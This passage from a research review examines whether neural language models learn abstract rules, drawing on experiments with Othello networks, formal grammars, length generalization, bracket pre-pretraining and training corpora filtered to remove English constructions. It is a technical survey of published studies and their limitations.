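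Another network learned two copies of ordinary Othello, one with scrambled move names, and found the same structure in both. Its internal representations of the two boards at first seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating them to line up as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random data treated the same way.

These results suggest that a network can represent the board separately from the choice between rules. They don't show that it could apply new rules to a familiar board, because training included both games. In the first pair of games, one set of local rules for legal moves could also have worked for both. The experiments used one architecture and one random seed.

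### What would show that a network has learned the rules?

High next-move accuracy is not enough, because the championship, Manhattan and chess networks had it and still failed in unfamiliar situations. The case for Othello-GPT trained on random games is much stronger, because it uses an internal board and treats different move sequences alike when they lead to the same board. But a complete enough set of local rules could also do this. The impossible boards in Li and colleagues' experiment consist of familiar lines of discs, so local rules could handle them too.

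The two explanations would predict different results if training left out one line of squares. The rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board. Researchers could discard every game in which a player could legally take corner A1 by trapping discs along the edge from A1 to H1. They would keep games in which A1 was legal only because of its other lines, and would not filter games based on the other edges. A control network would train on games filtered in the same way for a different corner.

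The researchers would have to discard games in which the move was available, even if nobody made it. Otherwise the training data would contain many positions where the move was legal but never played, and the network would learn that it was illegal.

They would then test both networks on positions where only the A1-to-H1 edge makes A1 legal. A network with one general rule for lines should predict the move, because its training data includes the same pattern on other edges and it has learned the positions of these squares from other games. A network with a separate rule for each line should treat the move as illegal.

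## Formal languages with fully known grammars

A formal grammar determines which strings of symbols are valid, much as the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal. Unlike the rules of Othello, a grammar can nest one phrase inside another. A program can again generate the training data and check a model's output, and researchers can leave strings of a certain length out of training as a demanding test of transfer.

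### Brackets and a string that only looks valid

A formal language is a set of strings made from a fixed stock of symbols, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that produces exactly those strings. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces a single placeholder, whatever stands next to it. This small grammar produces balanced brackets of two kinds, with S as the placeholder:

- S → (S)S
- S → [S]S
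- S → nothing

Applying the rules one after another, and deleting every leftover S in the last step, gives a valid string:

S → (S)S → ([S]S)S → ([(S)S]S)S → ([()])

Swapping the last two symbols gives "([())]", which is invalid because the second ")" comes while the "[" is still open. A learner that relied on surface statistics would accept this string. Each kind of bracket opens and closes equally often, no bracket closes before one of its kind has opened, and every pair of neighbors, such as "))" or ")]", also occurs in some valid string. To reject the string, a learner has to track the order in which brackets opened as well as how many are open.

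### Grammars with seven levels

Brackets are fairly easy to parse because each symbol shows whether it opens or closes a pair. Allen-Zhu and Li used harder grammars in the first part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes the invented biographies. Their main grammars have seven levels, with a start symbol at the top and the tokens at the bottom. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so a string can be up to 729 tokens long. In the five hardest grammars, every level below the top has only three symbols, and the tokens are the digits 1, 2 and 3. A short run of digits could have come from several different symbols, and finding the right grouping can require reading the rest of the string.

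The models were versions of GPT-2 with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated strings. Given the first 50 digits of a new string, they usually completed it without breaking the grammar's rules. Memorization can't explain this, because the hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

The models differed in their position encoding, which is how a transformer represents word order. The original GPT-2 uses absolute encoding, with a learned marker for each place in the text. Relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens. On the hardest grammar, KL divergence, a standard measure of how far predictions are from the correct probabilities, was about ten times as high for the absolute version as for the relative version. The absolute version even did worse than a model whose attention was fixed in advance and ignored the content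 of the string. Allen-Zhu and Li ran each experiment only once, but the absolute version also fell behind on the second-hardest grammar.

### Does the model parse the string?

The textbook way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and reuses the results for longer ones. In "([()])", the inner "()" is balanced, so "[()]" is too, and so is the whole string. In general, if a grammar has a rule a → b c, and b can produce one stretch of tokens and c the next, then a can produce both together. The program has to store a result for each stretch and, when it reaches the end of one, look up the result for the stretch before it.

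Allen-Zhu and Li looked for stored results by training linear probes to identify the symbol above each digit at every level of the grammar. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar.

| Level | Relative encoding | Fixed attention | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the digits) | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 95.8% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 93.2% | 59.1% |
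| 2 (just below the start) | 93.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

The training data did not include these symbols, so the models must have learned the structure from the digits. The models stored each phrase's symbol in their activity at or next to the phrase's last digit, where a probe could read it.

The evidence for the lookup step comes from attention patterns. After subtracting each attention head's general bias toward certain distances, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the last digit of a phrase attended most strongly to the ends of neighboring phrases, which is where dynamic programming would need to read.

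They call this strong evidence that the models largely imitate dynamic programming. It is good evidence for the storage but weaker evidence for the lookup. The model with fixed attention can't direct its attention to the ends of phrases, yet probes recover the structure from it just as accurately. The findings are also correlational, with no experiments like those that altered Othello-GPT's internal board. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that carry out the parsing algorithm, which proves that transformers can implement it but not that they learn to do so in training.

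A model could also arrive at a parse from associations. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated the correlations between tokens in strings from a similar type of grammar. These correlations are enough to reconstruct the hidden symbols, and correlations over longer distances reveal symbols higher in the grammar. So a model that learned from statistics may still have learned the structure.

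Allen-Zhu and Li's main grammars have no recursion: no symbol can appear inside itself. A new string therefore never nests more deeply than the training strings did. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that transformers, even large language models, have trouble with deeper recursion.

### Training on short strings and testing on long ones

A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to longer strings than it trained on. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 20,910 models and 15 tasks, training on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing on strings of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory needed to process them. The simplest languages need only a fixed number of internal states. Others need a stack, where only the top item is accessible, or a tape that can be read anywhere.

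The researchers compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, and gave some of the recurrent networks a stack or a tape. The table shows the average share of symbols each network got right on the longer strings.

| Task | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even count of a symbol) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% | 50% |
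| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 100% | 100% | 62.3% | 50% |
| Write a string twice | 50.3% | 52.8% | 100% | 52.8% | 50% |
| Sort the symbols | 27.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 91.9% | 20% |

The recurrent networks mostly fit the hierarchy, but the transformers did not. They failed at parity, which needs only two states, and succeeded at sorting, which ranks much higher in the hierarchy. Each score is the best of ten random seeds, so a bad seed probably doesn't explain the failures.

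Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail on longer strings because of position encoding, since these strings contain positions or distances that never occurred in training. In one transformer, the first layer's activity was similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at 150. However, they tried five encodings and reported the best result for each task, so choosing differently among the five would not have helped. The five included ALiBi, which *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) lists among the encodings designed to help with longer inputs.

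### Which rules carry over to longer strings

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that a transformer's success depends on whether it can carry out the rule easily. They made this precise with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a string.

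One conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. For instance, a model trained on a counting task with examples of only one length did not generalize to longer ones at all.

A small change in a copying task can affect whether models succeed on strings longer than those in training. If every token in a string is different, a model can copy it by finding the current token in the original and writing the one that follows. Models trained on such strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two kinds of token, the current token occurs in many places, so the model has to work out its exact position in the string. Models trained on this version failed on longer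 strings. Models also failed at addition and parity, even when the test examples were only five tokens longer than those in training.

The conjecture might only describe these results, so Zhou and colleagues used it to predict which changes would help. For addition, they labeled the digits to show which ones to add together and had the model write the answer from right to left, so it could carry as it went. After training on numbers of up to just over 40 digits, most runs added 50-digit numbers perfectly, including those with the longest possible chains of carries. Models that wrote the answer from left to right, which requires a longer program, failed on those chains until the training data contained more of them.

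For parity, they had the model write down whether the count so far was odd or even. Most runs trained on inputs of more than 35 symbols then succeeded on inputs of 50. But when the task was to find the most common symbol, written steps that would seem natural to a person made the model worse. The conjecture had predicted this, because the steps were harder to express in RASP-L than the original task. These successful predictions are the best evidence for the conjecture. Its weakness is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

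### What the proofs guarantee

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They consider a series of transformers with increasing context lengths. The transformer with context length n must perform the task perfectly on inputs up to length n/2 while minimizing a complexity penalty. If a single algorithm of a certain kind solves the task at every length, then from some n onward each transformer in the series is also correct on inputs up to length n. The algorithm may use position only through a repeating pattern or the distance between nearby tokens.

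The result applies to an idealized form of learning, since ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest perfect solution. The penalty also discourages attention between distant positions that never occurred together in training. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect.

To identify tasks the theorem covers, they used a language called C-RASP, whose programs count tokens and compare the totals. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program for one kind of bracket nested up to four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 throughout the string and ends at 0. It doesn't track which bracket closes which, so if it were applied separately to round and square brackets, it would accept the wrongly nested string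 "([())]". A model can therefore pass a test on one kind of bracket, at any length, by counting alone.

The theorem doesn't give a sufficient length for the training strings. Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate one from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. If the transformer stores its numbers with fixed precision, a sufficient length exists, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. These results assume perfect learning from every possible string up to that length, so they also apply to real training. But they describe the worst case, and many simple tasks need much shorter strings.

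Even with these limits, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the best available predictor of when transformers generalize to longer inputs. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that deeper C-RASP programs can solve more tasks. They also found that the theory predicted how many layers a transformer without position encoding needed on one family of tasks.

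The guarantees apply to transformers with absolute position encoding or none, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). Relative encoding did better on Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, but *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that a relative encoding that favors one distance over all others can't handle distances that grow with the length of the string. Copying involves such distances, since a model has to look back about 50 places to copy a string of 50 tokens and about 100 places to copy a string of 100.

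### Training on brackets before English

Some researchers think a formal language could also prepare a model to learn a natural one. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial data before its main training on ordinary text. Michael Hu and colleagues made an influential case for this in 2025, summarized in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). Hu's group trained a model with 1 billion parameters on brackets and then on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Training on brackets first lowered the model's final prediction loss by about 0.6 percent and improved its grammar scores. They argued that the brackets had biased the model toward hierarchical structure.

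k-Shuffle Dyck, the language that worked best for them, is a surprising choice for teaching hierarchy. Brackets of different kinds may cross, as in "([())]". Each closing bracket still needs an earlier opening bracket of its kind, but keeping a separate count for each kind is enough to check a whole string.

Two studies from 2026 tested the idea at larger scale. Stern and colleagues found no benefit when the bracket training used part of a fixed computing budget. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues found a benefit when the bracket training used additional computing.

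| | Stern and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 179 million to 881 million | 500 million to 7 billion |
| Natural text | Up to 50 billion tokens | 21 to 100 billion tokens |
| Artificial data | 1 to 10 percent of a fixed computing budget | 500 extra training steps |
| Compared with | The whole budget spent on natural text | No first stage, or 500 extra steps on natural text |
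| Main measure | Prediction of unseen web text | Average score on ten benchmarks |

Stern and colleagues tried brackets, two other kinds of artificial data, and computer code. None of them beat natural text for the same amount of computing. Even when only 100 million tokens of natural text were available, reading them repeatedly worked better than using some of the computing on artificial data. When they added a stage of artificial data without reducing the training on natural text, it helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text. With the best starting weights, the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

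Starting weights also explained an earlier improvement from training on patterns made by cellular automata (grids of symbols that change step by step under a fixed rule). Stern and colleagues first reproduced the improvement, a 5.4 percent gain in perplexity, which measures prediction error. They then made the random starting values that represent the tokens smaller. This improved the model that hadn't trained on the patterns by 9 percent, and the two models became indistinguishable.

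In Yamaguchi and colleagues' main experiments, bracket training raised the benchmark average by 0.8 points for models with 500 million parameters, 1.4 points for 1 billion and 1.3 points for 3 billion. It beat extra training steps on natural text in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by about a point. Models with 7 billion parameters also gained, but less. At 3 billion parameters, the benefit lasted through 100 billion tokens of training.

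But Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign that the models had learned anything about grammar. On BLiMP, a test in which a model should prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a gain larger than its variation during training. Bracket training did help models repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text, in all 12 comparisons. They therefore think that matching brackets teaches a model to retrieve something from much earlier in a text. Training on cellular automata, which aren't a formal language, helped about as much, since predicting each grid requires finding the matching cell in the previous one. Training on a task that only required removing duplicates lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points.

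This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and rests on four artificial tasks. Retrieval and benchmark scores also didn't always improve together. On one of the four text mixtures, the 3-billion-parameter model got better at repeating lists but no better on the benchmarks.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They agree that bracket training doesn't reliably improve grammar. They also measured different things, and a model can get better at retrieval without getting noticeably better at predicting ordinary web text. But they do disagree about benchmarks. Stern and colleagues' largest model, which had 881 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, gained nothing from brackets on 22 benchmarks. Yamaguchi and colleagues' model with 1 billion parameters improved on most text mixtures after 21 billion tokens.

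One possible reason is the comparison with natural text. Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that a restart harms a model trained on natural text throughout, so the extra natural text may have looked less useful than it was. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used a single random seed for most conditions and measured variation between stages of the same run, which doesn't show how much a second run would differ. Repeating their benchmark tests with several seeds, better starting weights and no restart for the natural-text model would show how much of the gain remains.

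### Rules without meaning

A model that completes new strings from Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar has learned something that applies to combinations it never saw, which counts as abstraction by the behavioral definition. But the strings always use the same three digits, so they don't test whether the model can apply the rules to new symbols.

Allen-Zhu and Li made the items more like words by giving each digit a set of words, from a vocabulary of 300, and replacing the digit with any word in its set. The model's representations of words from the same set became similar, although the training data didn't label the sets. It learned something like the difference between nouns and verbs purely from where the words occurred. However, all of these words appeared in training.

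Tosolini and Blevins (2025), in *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on invented languages and tested it on new verbs. The languages had between 1 and 64 verb classes, each with its own endings, much as Spanish verbs follow different patterns. After a million sentences, the models preferred the ending that agreed with the subject at least 97.5 percent of the time for verbs seen in training. They did worse with new verbs, especially in languages with many classes. Even after seeing one correct use of a new verb, whose ending revealed its class, the models chose between endings from the right and wrong classes no better than chance.

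Tosolini and Blevins conclude that the models had largely memorized which endings go with which verbs. The models' failure on words absent from training is hard to interpret by itself, but their high scores on familiar verbs don't show that they had learned a general pattern.

These languages also have no meaning, which Tosolini and Blevins acknowledge as a limitation. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same grammatical structure but describe different events, and a model can produce valid strings of digits without learning any such difference. In English, meaning also helps to reveal the structure. In "She ate the pasta with a fork", "with a fork" describes the eating, while in "She ate the pasta with a cream sauce", "with a cream sauce" describes the pasta. Readers can tell the difference because they know about forks and sauces, which a model can't learn from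 strings of brackets.

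## English with some constructions removed

Ordinary English has meaning, unlike strings of brackets, but nobody can list everything a model might learn from it. Researchers can still remove a single construction and test whether a model trained on the rest can judge that construction from indirect evidence.

### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", with the number first, and use "a" only with singular nouns. People accept "a beautiful five days", which breaks both patterns, but reject "a five beautiful days" and "a blue five pencils".

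Misra and Mahowald searched the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus for this construction and found 2,448 examples, which appeared in about 0.02 percent of its utterances. They removed all of these examples, then repeated other sentences so that the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The test had 2,027 examples, none of them in the training text, that people had rated above 7 out of 10 for acceptability. Each one competed with four damaged versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The model was correct only if it scored the intact phrase above all four. The score was

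score = (1 / n) × log (p₁ / p₂)

Here n is the length of the phrase in tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gives the phrase after the preceding words, and p₂ is its probability based on word frequencies alone. If p₁ is 10,000 times p₂ for a four-token phrase, the score is log(10,000) / 4, or about 2.3. The score divides by p₂ because removing sentences also changes how common each word is.

In another condition, the researchers reordered the words of the 2,448 phrases in a way that English doesn't allow, such as "five beautiful a days". They tested the new order against damaged versions of it.

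| Training text | Phrase tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | "a beautiful five days" | about 70% |
| Construction removed | "a beautiful five days" | 47% |
| Construction reordered | "a beautiful five days" | about 43% |
| Construction reordered | "five beautiful a days" | 37% |

A model that scored the five versions at random would rank the intact phrase first 20 percent of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though all four involve the same intact phrase. The 47 percent result is still far above 20 percent. Programs that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero.

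The models scored a real English pattern that was absent from their training text higher than an un-English one that appeared in it 2,448 times. Models trained without the real pattern also gave low scores to phrases like "a blue five pencils", which people dislike too. Something else in the corpus must have favored the real pattern.

### Removing the related constructions too

To find the source, Misra and Mahowald removed other material along with the construction itself:

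- 15,781 phrases like "the beautiful five days";
- 55,373 phrases like "a few days", which put "a" before a plural noun;
- 62,744 cases in which a plural measurement behaves like a singular noun, including the "a few days" type and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go";
- 571,874 cases of "a" or "an" before an adjective or number, so that adjectives no longer followed these words more often than numbers did.

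The results are average scores, not accuracies. Removing phrases with "the" had almost no effect. The other three removals had the largest effects, and removing the singular measurements made unseen examples of the construction 36.5 percent less likely on average. A random removal the same size as the largest of these did less harm, so the loss of text can't explain the results.

The models may have relied partly on shallow cues. In the unedited corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which already favors "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Balancing these frequencies also lowered the scores of a program that counts four-word sequences. The other removals had little effect on that program, so the models' use of "a few days" and "five miles is" looks more like abstraction.

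These removals mattered less when the training text still included the construction. In that case, models trained on the half of its examples with more varied words gave higher scores to new examples than models trained on the more repetitive half, much as pigeons transferred better after training on more pictures. Variety in the numbers was the only kind that made no difference.

### Fifteen filters and two kinds of network

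Results for one rare construction might not hold for others. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to 15 grammatical patterns that BLiMP tests. They started from 83 million tokens of Wikipedia and trained 160 models, half transformers and half LSTMs of about the same size.

Twelve of the filters removed a structure completely. One deleted every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The researchers then tested whether the model preferred "doesn't" to "don't" in such sentences, despite the plural "lights" just before the verb. The training data still included phrases like "a sketch of lights" as objects, and the model could learn from simpler sentences that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject. The other three filters removed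 a structure only when it contained words from the test, so the model had to generalize from sentences that used the structure with other words.

The transformers predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, with a perplexity of 47.1 against 53.6 (lower is better), but they did not generalize better to missing structures. Filtering lowered accuracy on the affected tests by about the same amount in both, 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs.

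The two designs may still generalize differently. Removing the prepositional phrases lowered LSTM scores by 23.2 points and transformer scores by 7.9. Removing sentences like "Only Bill would ever complain", in which "only" makes "ever" acceptable, lowered LSTM scores by 6.9 points and transformer scores by 29.3. With differences this large in both directions and only 15 filters, the comparison could easily miss a modest overall advantage for either design.

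### What a filter can leave behind

If a filter misses some examples of a construction, the model may be learning from those. Misra and Mahowald estimated that their filter missed at most 300 of the phrases it was meant to remove. To see how much 300 examples could teach, they put 300 of the phrases into an un-English order and tested whether models learned that order. The results barely changed. This suggests that the missed examples taught the models little, but it doesn't prove it, because their experiments also showed that models learn un-English orders less readily. Three hundred examples of the real construction, supported by phrases like "a few days", might teach more.

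Patil and colleagues preferred filters that erred toward removing too much. But their corpus was small, and models trained on more text might depend more or less on direct examples. *Under the Influence*, from November 2026, repeated the comparison with up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows accuracy on sentence pairs, where chance is 50 percent.

| Preferred sentence and alternative | 68 million tokens, full | 68 million, filtered | 5.6 billion tokens, full | 5.6 billion, filtered |
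|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself" / "herself" | 58.1% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 34.0% | 18.0% | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 21.8% | 12.6% | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 91.7% | 68.5% | 98.1% | 91.3% |

For the first three patterns, filtering did more harm at the larger scale, partly because the small models had learned little from the full text, so filtering could do them little harm. This may also partly explain the small average drop that Patil and colleagues found.

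However, the first two rows are a harsher test than Patil and colleagues' filters. For those rows, the researchers deleted every sentence containing words like "himself" or "anymore" to be sure of removing every example of the construction, so the filtered models may have failed because these words never appeared in their training data.

For the last two rows, the filters relied on automatic grammatical analysis and left the words themselves in the corpus. When the researchers checked 100 candidate sentences for each by hand, they found that the filters caught only 62 percent of the relevant questions and 78 percent of the "there are" sentences. Most of the misses came from garbled text that the software had analyzed wrongly. The same miss rate leaves many more examples in 5.6 billion tokens than in 100 million, so the 91.3 percent could come largely from examples the filters missed. Each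 model was trained only once, so small differences are unreliable.

Invented words avoid the leakage problem because they appear only where researchers put them. *Under the Influence* cites a 2024 experiment by Miyu Oba and colleagues that added such words to the training text. Some appeared in direct evidence, as in "[word] loves herself", and others in indirect evidence, as in "[word] helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalize from the indirect ones.

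*Under the Influence* therefore asks whether the earlier successes came from real generalization or from leftover word combinations. But Oba's models had to learn a property of a new word, whereas Misra and Mahowald's had to judge a new arrangement of familiar words. Tosolini and Blevins's models also had trouble with new verbs, in languages whose patterns they otherwise handled well. A model may extend a pattern across familiar words long before it can work out how a new word behaves.

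### How influence functions work

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related constructions mattered before they could test them. Researchers can instead search for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training sentence counted for slightly more or less. Retraining the model without each sentence in turn would be more direct, but it would take millions of training runs, one for each sentence in the corpus.

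The estimate compares the direction in which training on the sentence pushes the model's weights with the direction that most strengthens the preference of interest, such as "himself" over "herself" after "the boy hurt". If the two directions agree, the sentence supports the preference.

The comparison also has to allow for the rest of the text, which holds some weights in place more firmly than others. Suppose a model has two weights. A sentence pushes the first up by 2 and the second up by 1, while the preference grows with the first weight and shrinks equally fast with the second. The sentence seems to help, since 2 − 1 = 1. But if the rest of the text holds the first weight four times as firmly, the sentence moves it only a quarter as far. The influence is then 2/4 − 1 = −0.5, so the sentence does harm. In general,

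influence = p · H⁻¹s

Here, s is the sentence's push, p is the direction that strengthens the preference, and H records how firmly training holds each weight and each pair of weights. For a model with 67 million weights, H would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers use an approximation. The theory also assumes that training has reached the best possible weights, which is rarely true of a neural network.

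*Under the Influence* tested whether influence functions find the right sentences. The researchers took preferences that the full model had and the filtered model lacked, and inspected the ten most influential sentences for each. With the best approximation, 86 percent of these sentences contained the target pattern for "there are few cars", about half did for the questions and for words like "anymore", and 30 percent did for "himself". Searching for matching words found "himself" sentences every time, so influence functions are not the best tool for finding direct evidence. But many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

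### Retraining without the indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used the method on Patil and colleagues' 15 patterns and Wikipedia corpus. They trained five transformers on the full text and ranked all 2.4 million sentences by their influence on each pattern. They set aside every sentence that Patil and colleagues' filters would have removed, and took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, as indirect evidence.

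To check the ranking, they removed these sentences and retrained from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. For comparison, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12.

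The sentences were also fairly specific to their pattern. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered the score on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3. Related patterns, such as two kinds of subject-verb agreement, shared about twice as many influential sentences as unrelated patterns did.

One pattern concerned sentences like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where "themselves" must agree with "patients" rather than the nearer "couch". The indirect evidence for it included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", where "themselves" also agrees with the subject but no clause separates them. In general, the influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random ones did, but they met some of the filter's structural conditions at a median of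 4.7 times the random rate.

This is the best evidence so far about what models use besides direct examples, but it has weaknesses. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters missed, and any they missed could well be among the most influential sentences. The largest drops also tended to be on patterns the models had barely learned. On questions like "Should I ever join?", the original models were right only 31 percent of the time.

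More importantly, the direct evidence stayed in the training text. The experiment shows that indirect evidence helps when direct examples are also available, but not that it lets a model succeed without them. To test that, researchers would have to remove both kinds of evidence, as Misra and Mahowald did for one construction.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Studies of indirect evidence are relevant to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that children hear too little language to reject every wrong rule of grammar, yet settle on the right ones, and so must be born with some knowledge of how languages work.

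Questions are the classic example. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. A child could instead learn to move the first auxiliary. That rule works for simple sentences, but here it gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Sentences that show which rule is right are very rare in speech to children.

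Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four such rules. They trained models on 10 to 100 million words, and the smaller sets were mostly transcribed speech. For sets of up to 50 million words, roughly the upper end of what a child hears by age five, they made one version without direct evidence for the rules and one with that evidence restored at its natural rate. The table shows accuracy after training on 50 million words, where guessing would score 50 percent. The last column shows the accuracy of a program that counts runs of up to five words.

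| Rule | Transformer, no direct evidence | Transformer, with direct evidence | Word counts, no direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on questions ("What did the girl see whether he likes?" is wrong) | 72.2% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| Choice of auxiliary in questions | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |
| "Wanna" ("Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong) | 84.9% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

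Yang and colleagues emphasize that transformers beat chance on all four rules without direct evidence, even after 10 million words. This challenges the claim that only a learner with inborn grammar could make any progress. But progress on the choice of auxiliary is tiny. The word-counting program does better, and the transformer trained on 100 million words scored 51.9 percent, no better than chance. After 10 million words, the program also matched the transformer on "wanna", at about 77 percent. The results for the limits on questions and the use of "himself" are more convincing, because the program did much worse than the transformer on both after 50 million words.

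Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference, perhaps because it made up only about 0.2 percent of sentences for the choice of auxiliary and 0.07 percent for "himself" and "herself".

Children learn these rules more efficiently. In earlier experiments, their accuracy on "himself" and "herself" rose from 57.5 percent at about age four to 89.4 percent at six, while the transformer reached only 73.1 percent after 100 million words. The children acted out or produced sentences, whereas the models compared probabilities, so the exact gap between their scores is not very informative.

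Yang and colleagues also tried to give models a helpful bias by training them on brackets first, guiding their attention with grammatical structure, or limiting their memory early in training. Guided attention and limited memory improved scores on general grammar tests, but none of the three methods helped consistently with these four rules. The models may have needed inborn grammar, or something else they lacked, such as sight or a reason to communicate.

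### Learning what not to say

The indirect evidence discussed so far is evidence that a sentence is acceptable. Children also have to learn that some sentences are unacceptable, usually without anyone correcting them. After hearing "Dad boiled the water", they may say "Mom laughed the baby", but they eventually stop making such errors.

Linguists have proposed two explanations. In preemption, a child notices that people say "Mom made the baby laugh" where "Mom laughed the baby" would have expressed the same meaning, and concludes that the second is wrong. In entrenchment, every use of "laugh" counts as evidence against the forms that never occur, including "Mom laughed the baby". The two are hard to separate in people, because every sentence that counts for preemption also counts for entrenchment.

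Wang and colleagues, whose study of "laugh" came up earlier, separated them by editing 26 million words of conversation with children. The corpus contains 1,781 uses of "laugh" as a verb, 99 of them in the "made the baby laugh" pattern. They trained one group of models without those 99 sentences and another without 99 other uses of "laugh". They did the same for "go", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile".

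They then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "Tommy laughed Mary". They did not measure the model's preference, meaning how much more probable "Tommy made Mary laugh" was, because removing examples of the "made" pattern makes the correct sentence less likely. The preference would then shrink even if the probability of the wrong sentence stayed the same. An earlier study had measured the preference, which could create the appearance of preemption.

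Removing the "made" sentences lowered the probability of "Tommy laughed Mary", which should have risen if preemption were at work. The models seem to have treated "made Mary laugh" as evidence for "laughed Mary", perhaps because verbs like "boil" allow both patterns. When the researchers removed the "made" pattern for all verbs at once, they found only weak preemption.

Something else must therefore have led the models to score "Tommy laughed Mary" poorly. But the manipulation was very small for some verbs, with only 15 "made" sentences for "smile" and 31 for "sneeze". Preemption across all verbs is an unusual idea, since linguists normally expect it to work one verb at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest testing for it in people by teaching them an artificial language, so that the experimenters would know every sentence the learners had heard.

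## Models limited to primary-school text or to text from before 1931

Researchers can test one point of grammar by removing a construction from the training text, but to test what a model can do without having read about algebra or quantum physics, they have to exclude a whole area of knowledge. In 2026 two groups did this by training models from scratch. One group excluded material taught after Grade 5 in US schools, when pupils are about 11, and the other excluded everything published after 1930. Both models have billions of parameters and can answer open-ended questions.

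### Filtering the web down to Grade 5

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and reduced it to 88 billion tokens in five stages:

1. They discarded a page if people usually learn more than 5 percent of its words after the age of 12. Psychologists have published such ages for about 30,000 English words, and the researchers estimated the rest from how common each word is.
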